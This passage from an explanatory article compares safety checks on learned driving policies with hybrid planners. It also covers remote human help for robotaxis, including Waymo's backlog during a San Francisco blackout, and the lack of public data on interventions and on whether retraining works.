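Suppose a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared is 10 metres from a parked lorry, and the network outputs a command to drive towards it at 12 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 metres, so the check rejects that command and must substitute another, such as braking. A hybrid stack with the same stopping rule would never produce that command, even with a learned speed limit of 12 metres per second, because its planner would consider only speeds up to √(2 × 10 × 6), or about 11 metres per second.

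The two designs tend to fail in different ways. A check catches only the mistakes its rules describe, so a car that stops in the middle of a junction may satisfy every rule about collisions and still block an ambulance. In a hybrid stack, a learned setting can weaken the planner's own margins, as the extra collisions with TEB suggest. However, the learned driver can handle situations that a simple planner can't, such as edging into a gap that another driver is leaving open.

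Human help also works differently on the road. A Waymo car sends remote staff a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and they answer or suggest a route while the car continues to control its own motion. Because the staff don't normally steer, a delay on the mobile network is less dangerous than it would be with remote steering, but the car may have to wait for an answer.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed the limits of this arrangement. Waymo's cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But some cars asked staff for confirmation first, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed and the stopped cars added to the congestion. The same problem could affect any fleet whose robots ask for help when a place looks unfamiliar, because a flood or a blackout makes it unfamiliar to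 all of them at once.

### What the public figures leave out

For most of these systems, outsiders can't work out how often the human fallback is used. DARPA published distances but not intervention counts, and the Army published neither for AIMM. Robotaxi companies report distances and crashes, but they don't routinely publish how many help requests a car sends per thousand kilometres, how long it waits for a response, or how often the advice is wrong.

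There is even less evidence on whether corrections prevent later failures. RoMan's operators and TravSUITE's safety operator got their robots moving again, but neither study reports that the robot learned from the intervention. RACER's one-day retraining might reduce failures, but DARPA doesn't give failure rates from before and after it.

Such rates would be convincing only after a lot of driving. If a vehicle needed ten interventions in its first 100 kilometres and five in the next 100 after retraining, the rate would have halved. But a difference at least that large, in either direction, would appear by chance about 30 per cent of the time even if retraining had no effect. If the counts were 40 and 20 instead, the same halving would be hard to attribute to chance. The vehicle would also have to drive comparable routes both times, under the same rule for when the operator steps in.
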